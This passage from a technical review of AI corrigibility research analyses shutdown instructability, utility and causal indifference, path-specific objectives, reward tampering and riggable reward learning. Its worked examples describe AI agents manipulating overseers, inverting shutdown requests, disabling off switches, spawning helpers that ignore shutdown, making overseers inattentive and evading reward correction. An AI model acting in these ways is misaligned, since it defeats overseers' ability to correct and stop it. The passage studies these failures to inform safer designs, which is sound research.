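This framework separates beliefs from preferences, so it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Converting Bob adds to his false beliefs, so epistemic integrity rules it out. Nudging Diana needn't mislead her, and it may reduce the conflict between her wish to rest and her longer-term goals. Reflective endorsement alone would not have protected Bob, because it relies on his final self, as final reward does. The constraints have to be applied together, which requires a way to measure beliefs, layers of preference and factual error.

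Kanwal and Tran want to limit both how far and how fast a system changes people, but their formula for bounded influence doesn't quite do this. Suppose a preference lies on a scale from −1 to 1, the baseline is 0, and the limit for each step is 0.05. A system that moves the person by 0.01 per step breaks the limit at the sixth step, because the formula measures the total distance from the baseline rather than the latest movement. The budget has a similar problem, since a lasting shift of 0.05 uses up 0.05 of the budget at every step and exhausts a budget of 1 after twenty steps. Over a long enough period, any permanent change will exceed a fixed budget, however small or welcome the change is.

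The formula is also too lenient in one respect. It compares average preferences, so a policy equally likely to push someone to −1 or to 1 would count as having no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares whole probability distributions. All three problems look fixable, for instance by measuring how much the distance grows at each step.

A tolerance also protects some decisions better than others. If an agent may shift an overseer's valuation of an action by up to 2 points, it can't get approval for an action the overseer values at −10, but it can for one valued at −1, by raising the value to +1. An agent that proposes many actions will often find close decisions like the second.

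Kanwal and Tran do not specify the tolerances, the baseline or the measure of distance, and they describe these choices as partly normative. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor one for someone with an addiction. They also leave open who should make these choices. If developers do, their commercial interests may conflict with users' well-being, as Carroll and colleagues warn. If users do, the choice between initial and current preferences arises again. Users who set the limits once, at the start, are bound by their initial preferences even after those preferences change. Users who can revise the limits may allow more change because the system has already changed them a little.

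### When a whole society's values move

Lock-in could matter more if it happened to many people at once. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each user holds values V, the assistant has a picture M of those values, and changing social conditions favour values E. For a single user, the values change as follows:

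Rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how quickly the user adapts to new conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in the equations it is how strongly the assistant pulls the user back towards that picture. Because the picture is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls the user towards how they were before.

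If conditions drift at a constant speed v, the user eventually lags behind them by v(α + λ)/(λw), where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is the updating rate. With the paper's default settings (α and λ of 0.1, w of 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step), the lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 0.04. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this model, a stronger pull always increases the total error. Faster updating reduces the lag, to 0.048 if λ is raised to 0.5.

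Users have little chance of noticing, because their values and the assistant's estimate of them are both out of date and so still match closely. The gap between the two is v/λ, or 0.02 with the default settings, and doesn't depend on α. By the model's formula for trust, users keep using the assistant more than 99 per cent of the time.

Social conditions also depend partly on what people value. When Tomašev and colleagues add this feedback, the assistants slow changes in social conditions as well as in people's values, which the researchers call "double stagnation". For example, suppose institutions respond to people's values as quickly as people respond to conditions (both at 0.05). Norms then move at half the speed of the outside pressure if the assistants exert no pull, and at a third of the pressure's speed if they exert the default pull.

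Tomašev and colleagues use Pettigrew's terms to interpret their theorem as showing that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. They propose "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant weakens its pull when the user has fallen behind and restores it once the user has caught up.

To do this, however, the assistant has to know E, the values that current conditions favour. E then serves as a privileged reward function, which raises all the difficulties of choosing one. Adapting to E is also a gain by definition in the model. Tomašev and colleagues say they draw no ethical conclusion from this, and they acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. If conditions came to reward cruelty, an assistant that held people to their older values would be helping them, but this would count as lock-in under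 the model.

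## When the agent can alter the shutdown request

An overseer can act on their preferences only by telling the agent to stop. The off-switch game assumes that this order reflects what the overseer wants. But a persuasive agent might talk them out of giving it, or lead them to ask for the opposite of what they want. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models both possibilities by giving the agent one decision before the order and another after it.

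### A chain of five variables

Their model is a causal influence diagram, a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Some nodes are decisions, which the agent controls, and others are utilities, which measure how good the outcome is. The remaining nodes follow fixed rules, with some chance involved, and the human's behaviour is one of them. A shutdown problem is any such diagram that contains this chain:

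D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- **D₁** is what the agent does before the human makes a request.
- **H** is the human's request. H = 0 is a request to shut down.
- **D₂** is what the agent does after the request, such as obeying it.
- **S** is whether the agent has shut down, along with any other agents it has created. S = 0 means that it has.
- **U** is how good the outcome is for the human.

Unlike in the off-switch game, the agent's first move can change what the human asks for, through the arrow from D₁ to H.

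Keeping D₂ separate from S allows for an agent that tries to shut down but can't because it has already set other agents to work, and for a human who shuts the agent down whatever it decides. The human can follow any rule for making requests, rational or not.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes two ways an objective can lead an agent to affect a node such as H. The agent has an instrumental control incentive if influencing the node helps it achieve its objective. An impact incentive also covers influence that is only a side effect. A chatbot trained to keep people talking has an instrumental control incentive over shutdown requests, because fewer requests mean longer conversations.

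### Two chatbots with the same results

Such a chatbot is the main example in *Human Control*. Half of its users want the conversation to continue and half want it to stop. Continuing is worth +1 to a user who wants it and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0 to everyone. At D₁ the chatbot can leave the user alone or manipulate them, and manipulation makes them request the opposite of what they want. At D₂ it can obey the request or invert it. The four combinations give these results:

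| Chatbot's policy | User wants to stop | User wants to continue | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect, then obey | Stops (0) | Continues (+1) | ½ |
| Manipulate, then invert | Stops (0) | Continues (+1) | ½ |
| Manipulate, then obey | Continues (−1) | Stops (0) | −½ |
| Respect, then invert | Continues (−1) | Stops (0) | −½ |

The chatbot that manipulates and then inverts treats every user as well as the one that respects and obeys. It knows that its users ask for the wrong thing, so it can work out what they want and do that. But its users have no control over it, because it would carry on even if one of them recovered from the manipulation and asked it to stop.

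### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt look for conditions that guarantee the human an expected utility of at least zero, and they find three.

**Obedience** means that the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The notation do(H = 0) means setting H to 0 from outside and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The test therefore presents the agent with a shutdown request even if the human would never have made one. Without this intervention, an agent that made sure nobody asked it to stop would count as obedient, since it would never have disobeyed a request.

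**Vigilance** is a condition on the human, who must request shutdown whenever they would otherwise expect to be worse off. If U_off is the utility they would get if the agent shut down, the condition is

E[U | what the human observes] < E[U_off | what the human observes] ⟹ H = 0

Vigilance allows shutdown requests that aren't needed, so someone who always asks the agent to stop is vigilant even if they know nothing. Someone who knows more about the agent's plans can be vigilant with fewer requests.

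**Caution** means that shutting the agent down does no harm on average, or E[U_off] ≥ 0. This rules out agents that make themselves indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's records so that shutting it down is worth −100 and letting it run is worth −50. A vigilant human lets it run and gives no shutdown order for the agent to disobey, but still ends up with −50.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, cautious and certain to leave the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that every such policy has a non-negative expected utility, by dividing the situations the human might face into two groups:

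1. In some situations, the human expects to be better off if the agent shuts down. A vigilant human asks it to, and an obedient agent does, so the human gets the utility of shutdown.
2. In every other situation, the human expects to do at least as well as they would under shutdown.
3. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off], and caution makes E[U_off] at least zero.

Two of the chatbots in the table fail for clear reasons. The users of the one that manipulates and then obeys are not vigilant, because those who want to stop ask it to continue. The one that respects and then inverts is disobedient. The chatbot that manipulates and then inverts is also disobedient, but its users oddly count as vigilant even though they always request the opposite of what they want. They count as vigilant because the definition judges vigilance by what the agent will actually do. When a user who wants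 to stop says "continue", the chatbot stops, so the user loses nothing by not asking it to stop.

### How this compares with corrigibility

Obedience covers the first of Soares and colleagues' four criteria for corrigibility. It also covers much of the third and fourth, because the request has to reach S, which includes any agents that the agent has created.

Shutdown instructability is stricter about shutdown requests than some other definitions. Thorstad requires only that an agent not try to prevent these requests in the circumstances that matter. An agent that did nothing while its overseer dozed off would meet that requirement, but it wouldn't ensure vigilance, which shutdown instructability also requires. To ensure vigilance, the agent might have to wake the overseer, explain its plans or stop of its own accord.

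Carey and Everitt's definition also differs from corrigibility in that it considers only the agent's behaviour and its consequences, not what the agent is trying to do. Soares and colleagues wanted agents that do not attempt to manipulate people, and *Corrigibility Transformation* likewise defines a corrigible goal as one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. Carey and Everitt's conditions are easier to test because nobody has to inspect the agent's internals or assume that it maximises a utility function.

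The paper acknowledges that this also makes shutdown instructability depend on both the agent and the particular human. An agent that qualifies with an alert engineer may not qualify with a tired one on the next shift, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Shutting down without an order

Ensuring that the human is vigilant requires constant supervision, which is often impractical. Shutdown alignment, a weaker condition, requires only that the agent shut down whenever a vigilant human would have asked it to, even if no one asks. Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned, and a cautious, shutdown aligned agent also guarantees an expected utility of at least zero.

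However, shutdown alignment doesn't require the agent to obey anyone. The chatbot that manipulates and then inverts is shutdown aligned, because it stops for every user who wants to stop. Shutdown alignment is therefore a weaker form of control, even though both conditions guarantee the same minimum.

The gap between them narrows if the agent can't tell what the human wants without being told. By Theorem 10 of the paper, a shutdown aligned agent must leave the human vigilant and obey the requests they actually make if four conditions hold:

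- The agent is cautious.
- It doesn't shut down in every case.
- Its second decision reliably determines whether it shuts down.
- Whenever the human might request shutdown or fail to be vigilant, the agent can't rule out that shutdown would be better.

An agent that meets the last condition can't safely second-guess an order to stop. But the problem of fully updated deference arises again here, because an agent that has learned everything it can about the human's preferences may no longer meet that condition, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

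### What happens if the human's values change

A person who controls an agent should be able to change their mind and still have the agent do as they ask. Alexander Turner called this property non-obstruction and suggested that it is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents. Michael Dennis then conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. Carey and Everitt formalize both ideas.

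Their definition keeps the agent's policy fixed and changes the human. It replaces the human's utility function with a different one, and may also replace their rule for making requests. For example, someone who comes to like the chatbot might stop asking it to shut down. The policy is non-obstructive for a given set of such changes if, after each of them, the human does at least as well as they would if the agent shut down:

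E[U] ≥ E[U_off]

The respectful, obedient chatbot passes this test when a user changes their mind and says so, but the chatbot that manipulates the user and then inverts their request can fail it. In Carey and Everitt's example, a user who simply wants the chatbot to obey has an expected utility of −1 with this chatbot, compared with 0 under shutdown. The chatbot also fails if the user sees through the manipulation and asks for what they really want. It still inverts the request, so the user's expected utility falls from ½ to −½.

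Only an agent that always shut down could pass this test for every possible change, because a person might come to hate what any other agent does and still not ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance. In every situation where the human was vigilant before the change, they must still be vigilant after it. With that restriction, Theorem 14 states:

*A policy is non-obstructive for every vigilance-preserving change exactly when it is obedient and makes sure that the human is vigilant.*

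One direction follows from the earlier proof. We assume the human is still vigilant after the change. The agent is still obedient because its response to a shutdown request doesn't depend on why the human made it. The human therefore does at least as well as under shutdown, by the argument about the two groups of situations.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt start with a policy that is sometimes disobedient or sometimes leaves the human not vigilant, and construct a person for whom that one lapse is disastrous. In the running example, an overseer with an error rate of 0.1 isn't vigilant, because they let through a tenth of the bad actions, but waiting for them is still worth 5. If their values change so that a bad action is worth −200 instead of −10, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 200 × 0.1 = −2.6, and they would be better off if the agent shut down.

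Theorem 14 partly confirms Dennis's conjecture and shows why the definition requires perfect obedience and certain vigilance. But non-obstruction doesn't require caution, because it compares the human's results only with those under shutdown. An agent that has made itself indispensable can be non-obstructive, because the human would be even worse off without it.

A related theorem in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) concerns changes in the agent's environment. If every nearly optimal policy in one environment is expected to shut down within N steps, then policies that are close enough to optimal in a sufficiently similar environment will shut down within N + 1 steps. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

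This result doesn't depend on a vigilant human, but it covers only small changes and requires less of the agent. An agent counts as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists for a while or improperly influences the decision to shut it down. Gunter and colleagues note that shutdown instructability rules out both behaviors.

### An overseer who has stopped paying attention

The restriction to vigilance-preserving changes leaves out a case that is very important when the overseer can change. An overseer might approve every request without reading it because each of the agent's actions so far has been worth +10 to them. No action has needed stopping, so this overseer is vigilant by definition. If the agent is also obedient and harmless to shut down, it is shutdown instructable.

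Then the overseer's values change, and half of the agent's actions are now worth −30 to them. The overseer still approves everything, so the average falls to −10. An attentive overseer would have stopped the bad half and averaged 5. Because the inattentive overseer no longer asks for shutdown when they should, the change doesn't preserve vigilance, and Theorem 14's guarantee doesn't apply.

The agent may have caused this inattention, perhaps by sending so many requests that the overseer stopped reading them. If the overseer had missed even one action that needed stopping, the agent would have failed to ensure vigilance. But an agent whose actions are all good can make its overseer inattentive without violating any of the three conditions. The damage appears only when something changes, and by then the theorem no longer applies. To protect this overseer, a condition would have to cover shutdown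 requests they might need to make in the future, under values they don't yet have.

### Manipulation that the agent can decode

These problems can also arise in an assistance game, where the agent shares the human's goal. Carey and Everitt construct an example in which such an agent manipulates the human.

An operator wants the agent to shut down (0), do task 1 or do task 2, and all three are equally likely. Doing the task the operator wants is worth +1 to them, doing the wrong task is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent leaves the operator alone, they truthfully report what they want. The agent can instead manipulate them, which adds a bonus to their utility as long as the agent keeps running, but distorts their report. The manipulation moves the report one place along the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0 for one kind of operator and two places for another.

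With either kind of operator, an agent that leaves the operator alone and follows the report earns 1 in two of three cases, an average of 2/3. An agent that believes the report will move one place can do better by manipulating the operator and then moving the report back. The table shows what this agent does and what the operator gets with a bonus of 0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

| Operator wants | Report moves one place, as the agent believes | Report moves two places |
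|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Says "task 1", agent shuts down (0) | Says "task 2", agent does task 1 (−0.9) |
| Task 1 | Says "task 2", agent does task 1 (+1.1) | Says "shut down", agent does task 2 (−0.9) |
| Task 2 | Says "shut down", agent does task 2 (+1.1) | Says "task 1", agent shuts down (0) |
| **Average** | **+0.73** | **−0.60** |

If the agent's model is right, it beats the honest policy slightly, even though it ignores an apparent shutdown order a third of the time. If the model is wrong, the operator would have been better off with the agent switched off. Carey and Everitt give the averages as more than 2/3 and −2/3, which the example approaches as the bonus shrinks. (The formula printed in the paper has a bonus of 1, which would give 4/3 and 0.)

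With a bonus of b, manipulating the operator has the higher expected value when the agent's confidence in its model exceeds 1 − b/2, which is 95 per cent when b is 0.1. A smaller bonus raises this threshold, which gives some protection if the agent is careful but none if it is overconfident. Carey found the same weakness in assistance games with a wrong prior, but here the agent's own first move produces the misleading report. The honest policy earns 2/3 even if the agent doesn't know how manipulation would affect the operator.

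### Manipulation offset by benefits

Carey and Everitt admit that their conditions permit some manipulation. An agent can influence someone's mood, their preferences or their instructions on matters other than shutdown, if it does enough good to make up for the harm. In their example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure were worth 10 and the manipulation −4, letting the agent continue would be worth 6, and a vigilant human wouldn't have to stop it. The human would prefer the cure without the manipulation, but the only alternative in the model is shutdown.

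An agent could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. Thorstad allows agents to encourage shutdown requests and so might accept some versions of this, but the criteria of Soares and colleagues would rule it out.

Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The approval-seeking agent described earlier, which recommends every good action and two thirds of the bad ones, seems to be a counterexample. The actions it recommends are worth zero on average, so a vigilant overseer may let all of them go ahead. The overseer stops everything else, the agent obeys, and shutting it down does no harm, so the agent meets all three conditions. Yet the overseer gets an expected utility of 0, when an honest agent would have given them 4. The conditions guarantee that people end up no worse off than under shutdown,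 but they don't prevent an agent from depriving people of any benefit beyond that.

### Whose utility, and who knows it

Another gap is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, U. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to the three conditions, and it yields a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists. But designers would need to know U to check the conditions, and if they knew it, they could build an agent that maximised U directly, which would make shutdown orders much less useful. Carey and Everitt say this isn't a satisfactory solution, because corrigibility was supposed to protect people from errors in the utility function.

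Such an error would also affect the test. If designers wrongly believed that a bad action was worth +1 to the overseer instead of −10, an overseer who allowed it would count as vigilant. Carey and Everitt therefore see their definitions as a target for methods that don't require full knowledge of human values. For example, AI advisers might help people stay vigilant by debating a plan's merits, and penalties for large or irreversible effects might make agents more cautious. It is not yet known whether any of these methods can make vigilance close enough to certain.

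Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents might achieve nothing.

When the agent can change what the overseer wants, even perfect knowledge of the overseer isn't enough, because someone has to decide which of the overseer's preferences U represents. One example is the overseer who could be persuaded to value a bad action at +10. If U represents their preferences after persuasion, no action needs stopping, and an agent that persuades them and then waits meets all three conditions. If U represents their original preferences, the same agent fails to ensure vigilance, because the overseer approves actions worth −10. Theorem 14 doesn't resolve this, because it is about how a fixed policy would serve people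 with different values, not which values should count when the policy has changed them.

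## Designs that remove the incentive to influence the overseer

Carey and Everitt's conditions describe how an agent should behave but not how to build one that does. Most proposals change what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by influencing its overseer.

An example made for this report shows the problem these designs have to solve. An agent gets a reward of 10 if it finishes a task. The overseer has a 30 per cent chance of ordering a shutdown first, in which case the agent gets nothing. The agent can disable the shutdown button beforehand, which reduces its reward by 1. Its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it, so an ordinary reward maximiser disables the button.

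### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which pays the agent exactly what a shutdown would make it lose. As before, H = 0 is a request to shut down and H = 1 means that no request comes. The agent has a normal reward, R^N, for its task and a shutdown reward, R^S, which is 0 if it stops and −k if it carries on. Its total reward is

R^N if H = 1

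R^S + f if H = 0, where f = E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0]

(The last line of Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm has R^N where R^S should stand, apparently by a slip.) Averaging over the two cases gives

P(H = 1) · E[R^N | H = 1] + P(H = 0) · (E[R^S | H = 0] + f) = E[R^N | H = 1]

The probability of a shutdown no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent makes its early decisions as if no order could come. In the example f is 10, so leaving the button alone is now worth 10, while disabling it is worth 9. Provoking a shutdown earns the agent nothing extra. Once an order arrives, nothing the agent does can change f, and the penalty k gives it a reason to stop.

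But an agent that plans as if no shutdown order could come doesn't prepare for one. Suppose it can build a helper program that adds 5 to its task payoff but ignores shutdown orders. The agent builds it, because the compensation cancels even the penalty for leaving the helper running after an order. For the same reason, it won't maintain equipment needed only for a shutdown if doing so takes any resources.

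The formula has another gap. It averages over the cases in which no shutdown order comes, and the agent may be able to choose those cases. Suppose the task is equally likely to be easy, when it is worth 10, or hard, when it is worth 2. If orders come at random, the average without an order is 6. If the agent gives up 1 to make sure that the overseer panics and orders a shutdown whenever the task is hard, only easy cases remain, and the average is 10 − 1 = 9. Carey and Everitt draw utility indifference as cutting the arrow from the agent's first decision to the shutdown order. That seems right only if the order gives no information about how the task is going.

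### Preparing for both answers

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, closes both gaps. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)]

The agent considers what would happen if someone set the request from outside, either to "continue" or to "shut down", and has to do well in both cases. Building the helper is now worth 15 − k and not building it is worth 10, so the agent doesn't build it when k is more than 5. Causing panic no longer helps the agent, because the average under do(H = 1) includes the hard cases whatever the overseer does. That average stays at 6, and causing panic would reduce the agent's payoff by 1.

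Causal indifference yields a shutdown instructable agent under some assumptions. The important one is that an agent with no incentive to influence the shutdown request will leave the overseer vigilant, and Carey and Everitt construct a case where it fails. In their example, manipulating the overseer adds a bonus to the agent's normal reward, much as a chatbot might earn more by keeping people hooked. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the overseer to collect the bonus, even though neither has an incentive to influence the shutdown request. The overseer then sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they want, and their expected utility is −¼, whereas shutting down would have given them 0.

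A causally indifferent agent also has no reason to help its overseer use the button well. The far-sighted agent in the earlier illustration used resources on its overseer's practice because it gained from good vetoes. A causally indifferent agent treats the request as set from outside, so it doesn't consider how good the overseer's judgement is. It will obey a tired, misinformed or newly converted overseer as readily as any other, and it won't use any resources to keep the overseer from ending up that way.

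### Leaving delicate things out of the plan

Causal indifference blocks one path of influence, from the agent's early actions to the shutdown request. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the idea to anything designers would rather the agent didn't use to achieve its goals. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. Few people would trust a company to score those beliefs, and some would think it wrong to try.

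The designer splits the state of the world into an ordinary part, S, and a delicate part, Z, and picks a default action, ā. The agent scores an action a by the reward that would follow if S responded to a while Z developed as it would have under ā. The score therefore excludes any gain the action would produce by changing Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific agents with an example in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. A path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and computes its rewards as if they were still on the path. Under that calculation, pushing them doesn't clear the short route, so the agent takes the long one.

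If the person falls in for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. This is often desirable, since ignoring an open path helps nobody. But the agent can also cause the fall by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then deliberately took the path this had cleared. Similarly, an agent that accidentally persuades its overseer of something could then take advantage of the overseer's new belief.

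Designers also have to estimate how Z would have developed. They can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how Z usually changes, or freeze Z at its present value, as when a system learns someone's preferences once and then holds them fixed. A default policy of doing nothing gives something close to natural-shift reward. Experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions, and good simulators of people's beliefs are scarce.

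### No incentive is not the same as no influence

Farquhar and colleagues say that their agent may still affect Z, the delicate part of the state, even systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. The method is therefore safe only if Z is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. They compare this with computer security, where requiring people to type out a command to delete their files prevents accidents but wouldn't hinder an attacker. A path-specific objective removes the agent's motive to attack Z, but it still depends on Z being able to withstand accidents.

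The researchers tested path-specific training on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, and satisfied users come back more often. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate, but let the recommender build loyalty freely. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but some drift remained. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' preferences, and an accurate one changes them faster because it shows the same topics more often.

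An overseer's competence may be no more stable than these tastes. In the running example, waiting for an overseer with error rate e is worth 6 − 10e. Suppose the agent can send a full report, which keeps e at 0.1, or a brief one, which saves 1 but raises e to 0.3. If the designers mark the overseer's competence as delicate, with the full report as the default, the agent evaluates both options as if e were 0.1.

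| Report | Actual value | Value the path-specific agent computes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 5 |
| Brief | 4 | 6 |

The agent sends the brief report, which leaves the overseer worse off. An agent with the overseer's payoff and no blocked path would send the full report. Blocking the path removes the agent's motive to corrupt the overseer's judgement, but also its motive to protect that judgement. Since the agent still responds to changes that have already happened, it will also bypass the overseer if enough brief reports push e past 0.4, even though it never aimed at that result.

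Designers could forbid all influence on the overseer, as constrained real-time reward does, instead of only removing the incentive. But doing nothing is then often the only permitted policy. For example, an assistant that answers questions will influence the person who asked them.

### Judging the future by today's reward

An agent can also interfere with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering and distinguishes two forms. The agent may change the reward function itself or the information that the function receives. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, which pressed a lever to stimulate it until they forgot to eat, are a real case of the first form. If people's feedback trains the reward function, the agent can also change the function by influencing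 those people. The paper calls this feedback tampering.

One remedy is current-reward optimisation, in which the agent predicts future outcomes and scores them with the reward function it has now. In the paper's running example, an agent earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. If the agent could rewrite its reward program to output a huge number, its current reward function would score that future no higher, because it contains no extra diamonds. The agent therefore has no reason to rewrite the program.

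However, the same reasoning can make the agent resist correction. Suppose it has ten steps left and can deliver one object per step, but after two steps its user will change the reward to favour rocks. An agent that foresees this expects to deliver eight rocks after the change, which its current reward function scores at −8. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 − 8 = −6. Spending two steps getting away from the user and then delivering eight objects it currently values is worth 8. Everitt and colleagues also find that an agent that takes future reward changes into account preserves its initial reward function and avoids the user.

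The agent can instead plan as if its current reward function would stay in force. It then expects ten diamonds if it stays and eight if it runs, so it stays, and after the update it collects rocks. It has no motive to seek or prevent a change of reward, but only because it predicts its own future wrongly. It may begin a long job that its next goal will make it abandon halfway. It also has no reason to keep the update channel working, and might accidentally prevent the update by blocking the user's way with a pile of diamonds.

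### Learning processes that an agent can rig

The user in this example announces a new reward, but many designs have the agent learn its reward while acting on it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, ask when such an agent can steer what it learns. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function after each complete history. The process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by probability, is the same whatever policy it follows. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not affect.

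The paper's example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is an easy way to earn reward and yields 10, while medicine yields 1. The child may ask one parent.

| What the parents would say | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
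| Both give the same answer, either one equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

If the child knows that the parents disagree, asking the mother amounts to choosing a career. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child can't make either career more likely on average, but the choice of parent still determines the career whenever the parents disagree. The parents would always have to agree for the child to simply find out a fact.

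An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is certain to lose reward. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, so that asking the father is better by 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks the mother, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and only 1 from asking the father. The agent may also avoid learning. In a gridworld version, Armstrong and colleagues let an agent go straight for the money without asking either parent, in which case it treated both careers as equally likely to be right. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. It valued this at 4.9, which is half of 10 minus a small charge for moving. Judged by the parents' answer, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

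An agent can still benefit from manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The swap leaves the chance of being rewarded for a white victory at one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

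Armstrong and colleagues make a process uninfluenceable by replacing the actual answer with a counterfactual one. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise what the person would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own note, because the note gives it no information about what the person would have written.

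This protection is strong, but it has a serious drawback when the overseer needs to make corrections. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process which lets people modify it at run time "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers must settle a great deal in advance. But the agent's own conduct often prompts the correction an overseer most needs to make. If nobody had turned the agent on, the overseer would never have seen it misbehave or written a correction. The agent could therefore take the objection into account only by inferring it from what the overseer already wanted.

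### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives up on finding a single reward with the right incentives. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

1. **Deference.** It gets +1 for waiting for the overseer, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
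3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if every message it sends is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible actions.
5. **The task.** This is the ordinary reward, between −B and B.

The weights, α₁ to α₅, fall in that order, with gaps large enough that the lower items can't outvote the higher ones. Waiting beats acting by 2α₁ on deference. The most that acting could recover is 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from caution and 2Bα₅ from the task. One of the paper's conditions therefore requires that

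α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Nayebi proves that, under this and two similar conditions, the best policy in a one-round, partially observable off-switch game always waits, keeps the switch working and never lies.

Nayebi's agent avoids fully updated deference because its reason to wait doesn't depend on doubt about the task. It would wait even with the false prior that led the agent in the running example to bypass a competent overseer. The overseer's error rate doesn't affect its choice, so it would also let the toddler in the driverless car switch it off.

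The ranking gives narrower protection against manipulation. The model allows an empty message, and the truthfulness score only requires every message to be true, so an agent that says nothing gets the full score. The agent can also choose which truths to mention. A warehouse robot that keeps quiet about a broken bracket scores as well on truthfulness as one that reports it, and only its task reward could give it a reason to speak. Designers could add the overseer's understanding to the goals that the caution term protects, but someone would have to define that understanding, and Nayebi's proofs don't require the addition.

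If the overseer stops paying attention, the agent goes on deferring but the overseer may no longer benefit. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, and the guarantee of benefit, like Carey and Everitt's, assumes a vigilant overseer. An extension of the theorem covers many rounds, agents that create other agents, and utilities learned with small errors. With such errors, the probability of a violation stays below a bound that shrinks as the errors do. Nobody can decide in general whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules, but Nayebi shows that checking over a limited number of steps is feasible.

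### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Ranking safety first changes what the agent does even when it receives no order. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* aims to leave the agent's ordinary behavior unchanged. It starts by giving the agent a dangerous-sounding option to reject any shutdown or change of goal without penalty. An agent with this option has no reason to spend resources disabling a shutdown button.

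The design then makes accepting more attractive than refusing. Let Q(s, a, reject) be what the original goal expects to earn from taking action a in state s while rejecting updates. The new reward is

Q(s, a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them

where δ is a small bonus. The agent gets this reward when it selects the action, before carrying it out, and considers only the current step. With the figures from the start of this section and a δ of 0.1, its options are:

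| Agent's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, reject shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button, accept shutdown | 7 | 10.1 |
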